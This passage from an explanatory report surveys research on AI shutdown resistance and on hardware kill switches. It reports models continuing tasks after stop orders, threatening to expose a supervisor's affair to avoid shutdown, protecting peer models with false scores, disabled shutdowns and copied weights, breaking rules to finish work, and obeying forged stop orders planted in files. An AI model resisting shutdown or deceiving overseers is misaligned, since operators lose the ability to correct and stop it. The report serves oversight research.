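His first point is that the task was harmless. A model that keeps solving maths problems hurts nobody, so it has little reason to stop apart from the request itself, whereas a model that recognised a coming catastrophe would have a much stronger reason. But the models also had very little to gain by continuing, and Grok 4 continued in most runs even after being told to comply. Because the task was harmless, it is hard to infer from the result whether models would be more or less likely to stop in a catastrophe.

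He also objects that this was one study of one task. That was a fair criticism of the evidence from 2025, and later tests have had mixed results.

Third, Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky, and that the results for the other twelve models could be evidence against widespread resistance. This is right for the runs in which the models were told to comply with the shutdown. In the runs without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. He also describes these three as the most capable of the thirteen. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but a system able to cause a catastrophe would presumably be very capable too.

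His last reason is that clearer instructions removed the resistance in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment. He adds that the same happened when the models learned they were being shut down to make way for a better system. The experiment doesn't support this addition, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the news of the replacement to instructions that had already brought compliance to 100 per cent, and they meant it to provoke resistance. The experiment shows that the news didn't reduce compliance, but it can't show that an explanation helps.

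Thorstad is right that these maths problems can't be used to predict catastrophes. But the study does show that leading models could ignore an announced shutdown when nobody had told them beforehand to allow it, so their compliance can't be taken for granted.

### Realistic tests in 2026

The wording of the prompt affects other results from 2025 too. Thorstad recounts a test from the system card, the safety report published with a new model, for Anthropic's Claude 4. The model inferred from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that in March 2026 Google DeepMind researchers traced such findings largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without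 that language, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing. The researchers also found that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid both role-play and pressure of this kind. They gave ten models seven jobs that an office might assign to an agent. Each job had an approved procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. In one, the agent had to submit its analyses before the computer it was using went out of service, and the shortcut was to interfere with the shutdown. In another, it had to save a training run before a cost-control system ended it. Other jobs, such as dealing with a budget shortfall, did not involve shutdown.

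With eight versions of each job and three repeats, this made 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Comparing the versions shows what made shortcuts more common:

| Change to the job | Change in the rate of shortcuts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The approved procedure cannot succeed | +15.7 |
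| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules are vague | +4.8 |
| Success is critical | 0.0 |
| Existential language is added to the critical version | −0.5 |
| A permitted shortcut stops being useful | −7.6 |

Vague rules made shortcuts more common, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda would expect. Blocking the approved procedure had about three times the effect, even though the rules still forbade the shortcut. This larger effect fits the Palisade researchers' emphasis on incomplete tasks. In one blocked version of the budget job, GPT-5.5 reported that it was 500 credits short and left the job unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team without approval.

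These effects are averages over all seven jobs, most of which don't involve a shutdown, so they are only indirect evidence about kill switches. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also repeated the blocked versions of three jobs with the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Either reminding the models to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules or giving them an approved way to record that they were stuck cut this to 4 of 18. An agent that can hand over an unfinished job has less reason to resist a stop, but the follow-up was small and neither change eliminated the shortcut.

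Some models may also favour themselves when the facts leave room for doubt. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model judges whether a candidate should replace a deployed model. The model plays the deployed model in some runs and the candidate in others, so a judgement that changes with the role points to bias. In the deployed role, models tended to prefer themselves when the candidate was only slightly better, and did so less often as its advantage grew. Some caution about replacing a working system for a small gain is reasonable, but most models dropped it when they played the candidate, preferring themselves as soon as there was any difference.

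### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) reports results that are hard to explain by unclear priorities or a drive to finish the task. The researchers gave eight models jobs at a fictional company where following the instructions would cause another AI system, the peer, to be shut down or deleted. In one job, the model scored the peer's answers, and a score below a threshold would trigger the peer's shutdown. The researchers never told the models to protect the peer, but all eight sometimes did so instead of following the instructions. They gave false scores, disabled the shutdown or saved a copy of the peer's weights. The rates were higher for peers with a record of cooperating with the model, and reached 99 per cent.

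A peer also affected how some models responded to their own shutdown. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of runs when a peer was present and in 1 per cent when it was alone. Unlike most models, Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do work that would shut down its peer and argued that the peer deserved an appeal.

*Peer preservation in LLMs* describes an independent replication with five of the models. The replication confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. Potter and colleagues then reran that model with the same set-up and could not reproduce their own figures, possibly because Google had changed the model behind its public interface. Anyone relying on a measured rate would have to allow for unannounced changes to the model.

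The replicators also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models they tested, the employee received about as much protection as the AI system had. This counts against the idea that AI systems are loyal to one another. It fits better with one explanation Potter and colleagues suggested, that safety training gives models an overly broad idea of harm. Role-play and a genuine motive to preserve others remain possible.

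The prompts may also have contributed. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of completing the task. But *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* reproduces the standard instructions from the team's follow-up study. Those instructions tell the model to continue until it has no further actions to take and add, "You do not need permission to complete an assigned task." The researchers describe this text as eliciting agency, and the follow-up includes a version of the test without it. Whatever the cause, an operator who puts one AI system in charge of stopping another can't assume that it will carry out the order.

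### What developers report about newer models

Developers' system cards cover more recent models. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* summarises a simulation from the card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI published in September 2026. Across more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, the model made no attempt to get round a safeguard that reviews its actions, compared with 5 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also triggered about half as many warnings of serious misalignment. Nobody asked the model to shut down, so these results concern oversight in general, but the tasks were much closer to everyday use than a list of maths problems. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

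In 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

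## Shutdown requests inserted into ordinary work

The shutdown tests described so far mostly put models in situations researchers invented, and small changes in wording altered the results. *ShutdownMod*, which Param Biyani and five colleagues published in October 2026, puts the shutdown request into ordinary work instead. It turns a recording of almost any job an agent has done into a shutdown test, and gives the model a way to check who sent the request.

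### How the test works

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers record an agent's work on a task, including its instructions, its replies and the results of its commands.
2. They choose a point in the recording and discard everything after it.
3. They insert a shutdown request there and give the shortened recording to the model under test, which has to continue as though the work so far were its own.
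4. The model may ask for a check of the request's signature. A separate program, the controller, reports the result, and the model replies again.
5. Automatic rules score the reply.

To create a digital signature, the operator signs a message with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly that text. The model's instructions identify the operator's public key in advance. Each signature covers the request, the task and the time of issue, so it isn't valid for a different request or task.

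The model has four commands, which stop the work, postpone the stop, refuse it or ask for a signature check. Choosing to stop counts as compliance, with or without a check. Postponing, refusing or continuing to issue task commands counts as non-compliance. The controller blocks any further task commands.

The tasks came from three sources. SWE-bench Verified is a set of faults to fix in real software projects, and Terminal-Bench 2 is a set of hard command-line jobs for agents. The third source, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), contains almost 18,000 real sessions in which developers used coding agents on public projects. The developers chose to share their sessions, so they may not be typical users. They interrupted their agents in 4.5 per cent of turns, which makes an order to stop less out of place in these sessions than in a maths quiz.

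Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources. They used six kinds of request: a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident that needed the computing resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the agent had used 95 per cent of its text budget. They inserted each request at ten positions, for a total of 50 × 3 × 7 × 6 × 10 = 63,000 tests.

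### How often models carried on

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

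Most models nearly always complied, but in the unrounded figures every model failed to comply at least once across the three sources. Grok 4.6 almost always stopped, although the earlier Grok 4 was the hardest model to stop in the Palisade study. The two tests differ too much to measure an improvement, but one version's rate is clearly a poor guide to another's.

The table leaves out replies that neither stopped nor continued the task, such as empty or malformed ones. These made up 6.0 per cent of replies on Terminal-Bench. Models registered a stop in 96.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 90.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 96.7 per cent on SWE-chat. The rate on Terminal-Bench was only 71.5 per cent for DeepSeek and 73.9 per cent for Qwen. An empty reply does no further work, but it leaves the operator unsure whether the agent has accepted the order.

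The kind of request also mattered. Cancelling the task produced the lowest rate of non-compliance from every source, never more than 1.1 per cent overall. That request said nobody would use the model's changes, which gave it little reason to finish. This fits the Palisade researchers' emphasis on incomplete tasks, though the six requests differed in several ways at once. Some individual results were much worse than the averages. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27 per cent of production-incident requests and 2 per cent of cancellations. On SWE-chat its worst result was 18 per cent, for the plain order to stop.

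The riskiest stage of a task varied. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6 per cent in the first tenth of the recording to 6.1 per cent in the last. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, largely because it questioned the request's authenticity less often as the task went on.

### Carrying on after a verified request

Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't stop. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of non-compliant replies came after a successful check, compared with 25.1 per cent on SWE-bench and 11.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench. These are shares of a small number of failures. After a successful check, models failed to comply in about 0.3 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 0.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.1 per cent on SWE-chat. Qwen had the highest rate of any model, 5.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

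Some failures look like mistakes with the commands, because the model agreed to stop and didn't ask for a delay but chose the command to postpone. Others were deliberate by the model's own account, as when Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it, explaining that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

Biyani and colleagues had another AI model sort the non-compliant replies by the reason given:

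| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Agrees to stop, but chooses to postpone | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| No reason | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Anything else | 12.0% | 10.1% | 17.8% |

In a few replies, the model treated the order as a deadline. After receiving a budget warning with an instruction to terminate immediately, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

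A model's stated reason for a decision may not be what caused it. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) examined whether four leading models would look for evidence of a risk before they acted, and found that their explanations did not reliably reveal what governed their decisions. The shutdown results call for similar caution, because most of the Terminal-Bench replies that called the request suspicious came from Qwen, and the models giving those replies rarely used the signature check that could have shown whether the request was genuine.

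### Requests with no signature

An agent has good reason to doubt the source of an unsigned order to stop. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) explains that language models don't inherently distinguish trusted instructions from hostile text in the data they read. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, placing instructions in content that a model will process. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) gives the example of job applicants who hide instructions in their CVs for the model that screens them.

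Biyani and colleagues ran the same six requests on the two benchmarks with no trusted key and no signature check, collecting about 300 replies from each model on each benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5's non-compliance rate rose from 0 to 23.0 per cent, Kimi's from 3.9 to 29.1 per cent and Qwen's from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent. In most of the non-compliant replies on the two benchmarks, the model continued the task or did not answer the request.

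The scoring exaggerates the increase, because these runs count a reply with no decision as non-compliant and the main runs don't. The share of replies in which Fable 5 registered a stop still fell substantially, from 93.9 to 77.0 per cent. Half of its 69 failures followed the budget warning, the request that sounds least like an order from a person. DeepSeek registered a stop more often without the check (93.3 per cent of replies) than with it (71.5 per cent). The procedure for checking signatures may have made it harder for DeepSeek to give a valid reply.

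Models from the same developer can differ widely. In a smaller test on SWE-bench, the researchers gave 19 models only the plain order to stop, again with no signature. Fifteen of them stopped in at least 90 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5 stopped in every run, but its Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44 per cent of runs.

### Stopping for a forgery

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and stop when nobody with authority has asked it to. To test for this, the researchers hid the overseer's emergency halt request in files and database results that the agent would read during Terminal-Bench tasks. They planted 32 requests for each model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them.

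The table shows both errors when models had no signature to check. The middle column covers only genuine requests with the same wording as the planted ones, 50 for each model.

| Model | Failed to stop, all six genuine requests | Failed to stop, genuine overseer request | Stopped, planted overseer request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 0% | 81% |
| Grok 4.6 | 7% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 4% | 0% | 38% |
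| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 23% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 48% | 18% | 0% |

A designer could eliminate either error, ignoring genuine shutdown orders or obeying forged ones, by accepting the other. An agent that stops whenever it reads an order to stop will never miss a genuine one, but anyone who can put text in front of it can switch it off, including intruders on a network it is monitoring. An agent that ignores every such order can't be fooled by a forgery, but its operators can't shut it down by request. A low non-compliance rate therefore doesn't show that a kill switch is reliable unless the agent also rejects forged orders.

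The relative importance of the two errors depends on the job. Suppose genuine and forged requests are equally common, and missing a genuine one is c times as bad as obeying a forged one. In the overseer results, the weighted error total per 100 requests of each kind is 81 for Gemini, 18c for Qwen and about 4c + 3 for Fable 5. Gemini therefore does better than Qwen only if c is above 4.5, while Fable 5 does better than both for any c between about 0.2 and 20.

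Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents that can't check a request's source trade ignoring genuine requests against obeying forged ones. The results for all six requests support this, since the models that stopped most reliably were generally the easiest to fool. The comparison of identical wording supports it less well. Six of the seven models obeyed at least 96 per cent of the genuine overseer requests, and Fable 5 did so while stopping for only one of the 32 forgeries. Its response presumably depended partly on where the text appeared. The samples are small, and an attacker who knew which cues mattered could write a better forgery.

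### What authentication solves

A signature is harder to fake than a position in the text. *Prompt Fencing* says it aims to guarantee that untrusted input can't forge or alter a trusted instruction. With that guarantee, an agent could obey every genuine shutdown request and ignore every forgery, so designers would no longer have to accept more of one error to reduce the other.

*ShutdownMod* doesn't test whether models use signatures in this way. The researchers planted forged requests only in the runs without signatures, and every completed check on the two benchmarks confirmed that the request was genuine. Nobody has seen what these models do after a failed check, and some might never check at all. GPT-5.6-Sol complied with almost every request but verified the signature in only 7 to 23 per cent of tests, depending on the source. Each request included a statement that it was signed, so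 a forgery with the same statement might have stopped the model too.

A valid signature also doesn't make a model obey, as the replies after successful checks show. It gives no protection if someone steals the operator's key, and it doesn't settle who should hold a key, which Perez considers the central gap.

A model given a rule about whom to trust may not follow it reliably. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) reports a pilot in which a model answered 45 of 64 questions correctly from material with labelled sources. The model answered only 32 correctly after the material was supplemented with contradictory summaries that should have made no difference. When software kept the summaries from reaching the model, the score stayed at 45. The pilot was a small test of one model, but a kill switch involves the same choice between relying on the model to follow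 a rule and enforcing the rule in software. Software that can verify the signature on a shutdown request can also end the session itself, whether or not the model complies.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that careful design may keep a system secure even if its language model is vulnerable. Applied to shutdown, such a design would ensure that text in a file could never trigger the switch, even if the model accepted it as a genuine stop order.

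### Whether the tests looked like tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will make it look safer than it is in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that six models internally represented the difference between test prompts and ordinary ones. Those internal signals barely matched what the models wrote about being tested, so a model that doesn't mention a test may still have detected it.

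Standard benchmarks are easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts into real use and evaluations. It labelled as evaluations at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations, including SWE-bench, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The researchers then kept the openings of real conversations and generated new replies, much as *ShutdownMod* does. The resulting transcripts looked far more like real use than like traditional evaluations.

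It is less certain how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026), Qwen3-32B refused 79.8 per cent of harmful requests when it wrote that someone was testing its safety and 34.7 per cent when it mentioned no test, but the requests that made it suspect a test may also have been more obviously harmful. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) varied the framing of harmful requests to 35 models. Telling them a grader would assess the reply cut average compliance from 18 to 13 per cent, but telling them the situation was real cut it to 12 per cent. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, one model guessed that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

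If a model recognised a shutdown test, that could raise or lower the measured non-compliance rate. The model might stop because that was the result the testers wanted to see. It might also carry on, since Gemini sometimes treated the shutdown message in the maths test as part of the puzzle.

Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average scores were:

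| Source | Before the shutdown request | With the request and reply |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 0.430 | 0.788 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.920 | 0.948 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.973 | 0.975 |

The judges were suspicious of almost everything, giving even transcripts of real use from a separate collection an average suspicion score of 0.807. By that standard, the SWE-chat tests looked about as real as real use. The shutdown exchange still made them look suspicious, nearly doubling their score when it appeared. Requests late in a session, after more of the developer's original work, scored 0.74, compared with 0.85 for early ones.

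These scores are the opinions of outside judges who saw both the request and the reply, so they don't establish what the tested models recognised. The non-compliance rate on SWE-chat was between the rates on the two benchmarks. Resistance was therefore not markedly higher on less recognisable tests, but the comparison is rough because the three sources used different interfaces and scoring rules.

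### Asking a model to stop and stopping it

Replaying recordings lets researchers test many models cheaply on the same work and add new sessions as developers produce them. However, the tested model joins the work partway through, and in the SWE-chat tests a different model may have done everything before that point. The researchers also chose sessions that began with a single task and involved a moderate number of actions, so the sample leaves out long collaborations in which a developer keeps changing the instructions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) partly addresses this gap by interrupting web agents during a task to add to, revise or withdraw part of a request, but it doesn't order them to shut down.

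The model responds to each test in text, so choosing to stop doesn't end a running process, and the test can't establish whether a process would stay ended. The model's goals also come from its assigned task, so the tests don't cover goals it acquired in training.

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending a shutdown request would score as fully compliant. They suggest future tests in which the agent can influence whether and when the request arrives.

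The operator in these tests asks the model to stop and waits for an answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point and the agent can't tamper with the controls. It advises developers to build these controls outside the agent's reasoning, with a range of responses from slowing the agent down to terminating it. A model's answer to a shutdown request doesn't necessarily show whether people could stop it with such controls.

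## Chips that stop working without a renewed permit

A model can't run without chips, so a switch inside the chips could stop it even if it didn't comply with a shutdown request. Several research groups have proposed AI chips that work only while they hold a valid permit, a short message that an authority has signed with its private key. The authority stops a chip by declining to renew its permit.

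Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a stop command. They consider an expiring permit the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, compares it to a deadman's switch, which stops a train when the driver lets go of a handle. An expiring permit would work even on chips in unknown places, where nobody could cut the power.

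### From issue to expiry

Petrie's design goes through the same cycle for every permit:

1. **Request.** A circuit on the chip generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority that issues permits.
2. **Issue.** If the issuer is willing to let the chip continue, it signs a permit for that number.
3. **Check.** The circuit uses the issuer's public key, which the manufacturer has fixed in the hardware, to confirm that the permit is genuine and matches the number. The number is new each time, so an old permit is useless.
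4. **Use.** A valid permit adds to an allowance stored on the chip, and every operation uses some of it up.
5. **Expiry.** When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing a job that the chip can't work without. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

The chip checks the permit itself, without needing a network connection. In an isolated data centre, someone could carry the numbers out and the permits in on a storage device.

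The length of the permit sets the longest delay before a chip stops. Suppose each permit lasts seven days and the chip gets a new one every day. The chip will run for another seven days if the issuer decides to stop it just after a renewal, and for another six if the issuer decides just before one. In general, with permits of length L renewed at intervals of R, the chip stops between L − R and L after the decision.

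| Permit length | Renewal interval | Time from decision to stop | Longest lost connection the chip is sure to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 12 to 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 to 7 days | 6 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 60 to 90 days | 60 days |

A chip can't distinguish a withheld permit from a broken connection, so the shortest possible delay in shutting down an unwanted system equals the longest outage the chip is designed to tolerate. Petrie suggests permits that last for days.

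Waiting for a permit to lapse is slow in an emergency. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the seven-day permits in the table would have let OpenAI's chips run for almost another week after the company had traced the agents. OpenAI didn't need a permit to lapse because it could stop those agents directly. Permits matter more when the operator can't or won't stop the system, or when thieves have the chips.

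Petrie's allowance is also measured in operations rather than hours, so an allowance that lasts a week at full speed would last ten weeks at a tenth of the speed. The issuer therefore knows how much more work a chip can do, but not exactly when it will stop.

### The early proposals

In 2024, researchers from universities and industry, working with the University of Cambridge, argued that restricting computing power is a good way to control AI, because computing power is easy to detect, measure and withhold, and only a few companies make the chips. According to HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, one of their suggestions was a secondary processor holding a certificate that a regulator would periodically renew. They noted that not all their suggestions were feasible or free of drawbacks.

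Two American think tanks published related studies the same year. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) called the permit an operating licence, while Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND called a similar mechanism offline licensing. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a companion proposal from RAND, the "fixed set". It would allow fast communication only within approved groups of chips, making it harder to assemble a large system from scattered hardware.

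*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites both think tanks for the idea that a chip whose permit lapses should lose some of its capability instead of shutting down at once. A hospital or bank with a late permit would then have a slow system rather than none, but a dangerous system would also keep running, though slowly.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie had earlier proposed a permit system that uses the security hardware and firmware (the low-level software that operates a device) already on some chips. He considered this the fastest way to get an off-switch, but a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might need to defeat only one mechanism.

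His later design therefore puts thousands of independent circuits, called security blocks, on each chip. Every block checks its own permits and performs some small but essential job, such as addition or directing data to the right part of the chip. An attacker, who normally has to succeed only once, would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the work they do.

The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. Petrie would also mix several designs, some based on different kinds of cryptography and some that use no cryptography, so that a flaw in one design wouldn't unlock the whole chip.

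So many blocks create a reliability problem. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly locking and they failed independently, about 1 per cent of chips with 10,000 blocks would stop working. Petrie accepts that faulty blocks could prevent legitimate use, but expects manufacturers to control the risk with the methods they use for other components. His design exists only on paper, and adding it to a real chip would need the support of a leading chip designer.

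### A supervising processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and three co-authors also developed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, in work commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. A flexHEG puts the AI chip and a second "guarantee processor" inside a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect everything that goes in or out.

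The processor can be more selective than a simple lock. It could require a permit for any use of the chip, which would make it an off-switch, or only for very large training runs. It could also enforce rules that apply to everyone, such as a limit on the computing power used to train any one model. To keep the rules current, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could block the chip unless the owner installs an update at regular intervals, such as every three months. Someone who tried to stop a chip by withholding updates might then have to wait three months.

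*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers building the mechanism into new chips, adding hardware to existing ones, and changing only firmware or software. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect a highly secure one could take several years and early versions might have to compromise on security.

Even a perfect guarantee processor could monitor only the computation. If a model searches a computer system for weaknesses, the processor can't detect whether the user means to repair or exploit them. Someone outside the chip still has to decide when to withhold a permit.

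### When the owner is the adversary

Tamper resistance makes a device hard to open or alter without breaking it or leaving evidence. A flexHEG's enclosure would detect interference and erase the chip's secret keys, and could also disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues would keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The main design for Petrie's security blocks resists tampering in another way, by storing no extractable secret on the chip.

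A chip is hardest to protect from someone who physically possesses it. An attacker on a network can only send messages to the chip, whereas its owner can work on it in private for as long as necessary and start again on another if it breaks. Petrie's main goal is therefore to prevent a secret project with a budget of $1 billion from using 10,000 or more chips without permission, rather than to protect every chip. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 on each chip. He treats resistance to governments as a more ambitious goal, but flexHEGs would have to achieve it because rival states are supposed to rely on them.

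*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which is 45 times the number in Petrie's goal.

A permit requirement should be harder for an AI system to get around than for the chip's owner. Software can't rewire a circuit, so to keep running, a model would need help from people or machines with physical access to the chip, or from whoever issues the permits. But Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that chip licensing is designed to keep out unauthorised people and doesn't help when an AI system's aims differ from those of an authorised user. An honest company running a misbehaving model would keep receiving permits until somebody noticed the problem.

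### The issuer as a point of failure

Whoever holds the signing key controls every chip that depends on it. Anyone who stole the key could issue unlimited permits, which would disable the off-switch. If the issuer lost every copy of the key, all the chips would stop for good. Petrie's remedies include backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several independent parties must sign each permit.

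The number of signatures determines who can stop the chips. Suppose five governments hold keys:

| Signatures needed | Governments that must refuse to stop the chips | Keys a thief needs to keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

If one government's signature is enough to renew a permit, no government can shut down another's chips, but a single friendly government can keep a dangerous system running. If all five must sign, the switch is hard to defeat, but any one of them can turn off everyone's chips by refusing. With a general off-switch, that could do enormous damage. A majority rule avoids both extremes, but several governments must then agree to a stop. Petrie and colleagues mention all three arrangements and suggest that requiring signatures from all or most governments would make the system internationally accountable.

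Petrie and colleagues would limit the damage from a wrongly refused permit with a "baseline ruleset", a set of uses that remain available without a permit, which they compare to a bill of rights. These uses might include computing on small groups of chips, or running a model that the authorities had approved as safe. However, a model that fits on a small group of chips might keep running after the issuer tried to stop it, and an approved model might turn out to be dangerous. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in the baseline would be hard to correct later.

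The permit issuer's computers would also need protection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its open research questions how to secure an off-switch against human hackers and against a misaligned AI that might use it to shut down other AI systems.

### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, rejects the idea entirely. Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. China was suspicious of the chips too, and PC Gamer reports that its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20 chips sold in China had hidden access.

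The company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied to both in August 2025 with NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that kill switches in chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would destroy trust in American technology. NVIDIA's processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so a hostile shutdown could disrupt those systems as well as chatbots. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with a government backdoor, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. He compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

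Some of these arguments are weaker against expiring permits than against a hidden remote control. Reber's warnings about secret backdoors don't apply to flexHEGs, whose designers want them to be open source so that every party can inspect them. A permit system also wouldn't give hackers an "off" command to send. They would have to disrupt the issuer until permits ran out, and with the seven-day permits above, every chip would have at least six days left while the issuer recovered. This delay protects against a hostile shutdown, though it also makes permits too slow for an emergency.

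The damage to trust is harder to address. Buyers would have to believe that the chip they received matched the published design, so Petrie proposes that auditors take apart and photograph a sample of manufactured chips. He also notes that each request would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, and the owner of an isolated data centre might fear that secrets were leaving with them. A foreign government that already suspects hidden access in ordinary chips seems unlikely to accept chips that openly depend on another country's permission, which may be why Petrie and colleagues emphasise shared control so heavily.

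The parking-brake comparison is accurate, because permits are meant to let someone other than the owner stop the chip. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide permit system "would have significant potential for abuse". Their justification assumes that AI could become as dangerous as nuclear technology, and they don't expect major states to adopt the system unless those states come to believe this too. Someone who rejects that assumption has little reason to accept the risk of a wrongful shutdown.

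### Slowing the chip down

Ma and Forzani, two Princeton engineers, and their co-authors propose a less drastic control, in which circuits would restrict a chip's internal memory while it runs. They argue that shutting down the whole chip also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure. In simulations of an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre chip, cutting one memory resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 per cent, so a one-hour job could take five hours.

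Shrinking the L2 cache, a shared memory, greatly slowed a language model while it processed its prompt, but had little effect while it generated its answer. Making the cache slower to respond mainly slowed the model while it generated its answer. Operators could therefore use these controls to target one kind of work without much effect on other programs on the chip.

A slower system gives people more time to investigate, but it is still running. Ma and Forzani also leave open what would trigger the restriction. One of their two options is a signed message from a trusted authority, which an owner who wanted full speed could try to block. This weakness led Petrie and colleagues to prefer permits that expire. Triggering the slowdown when a permit lapses, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes, would avoid this problem.

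### What exists at the end of 2026

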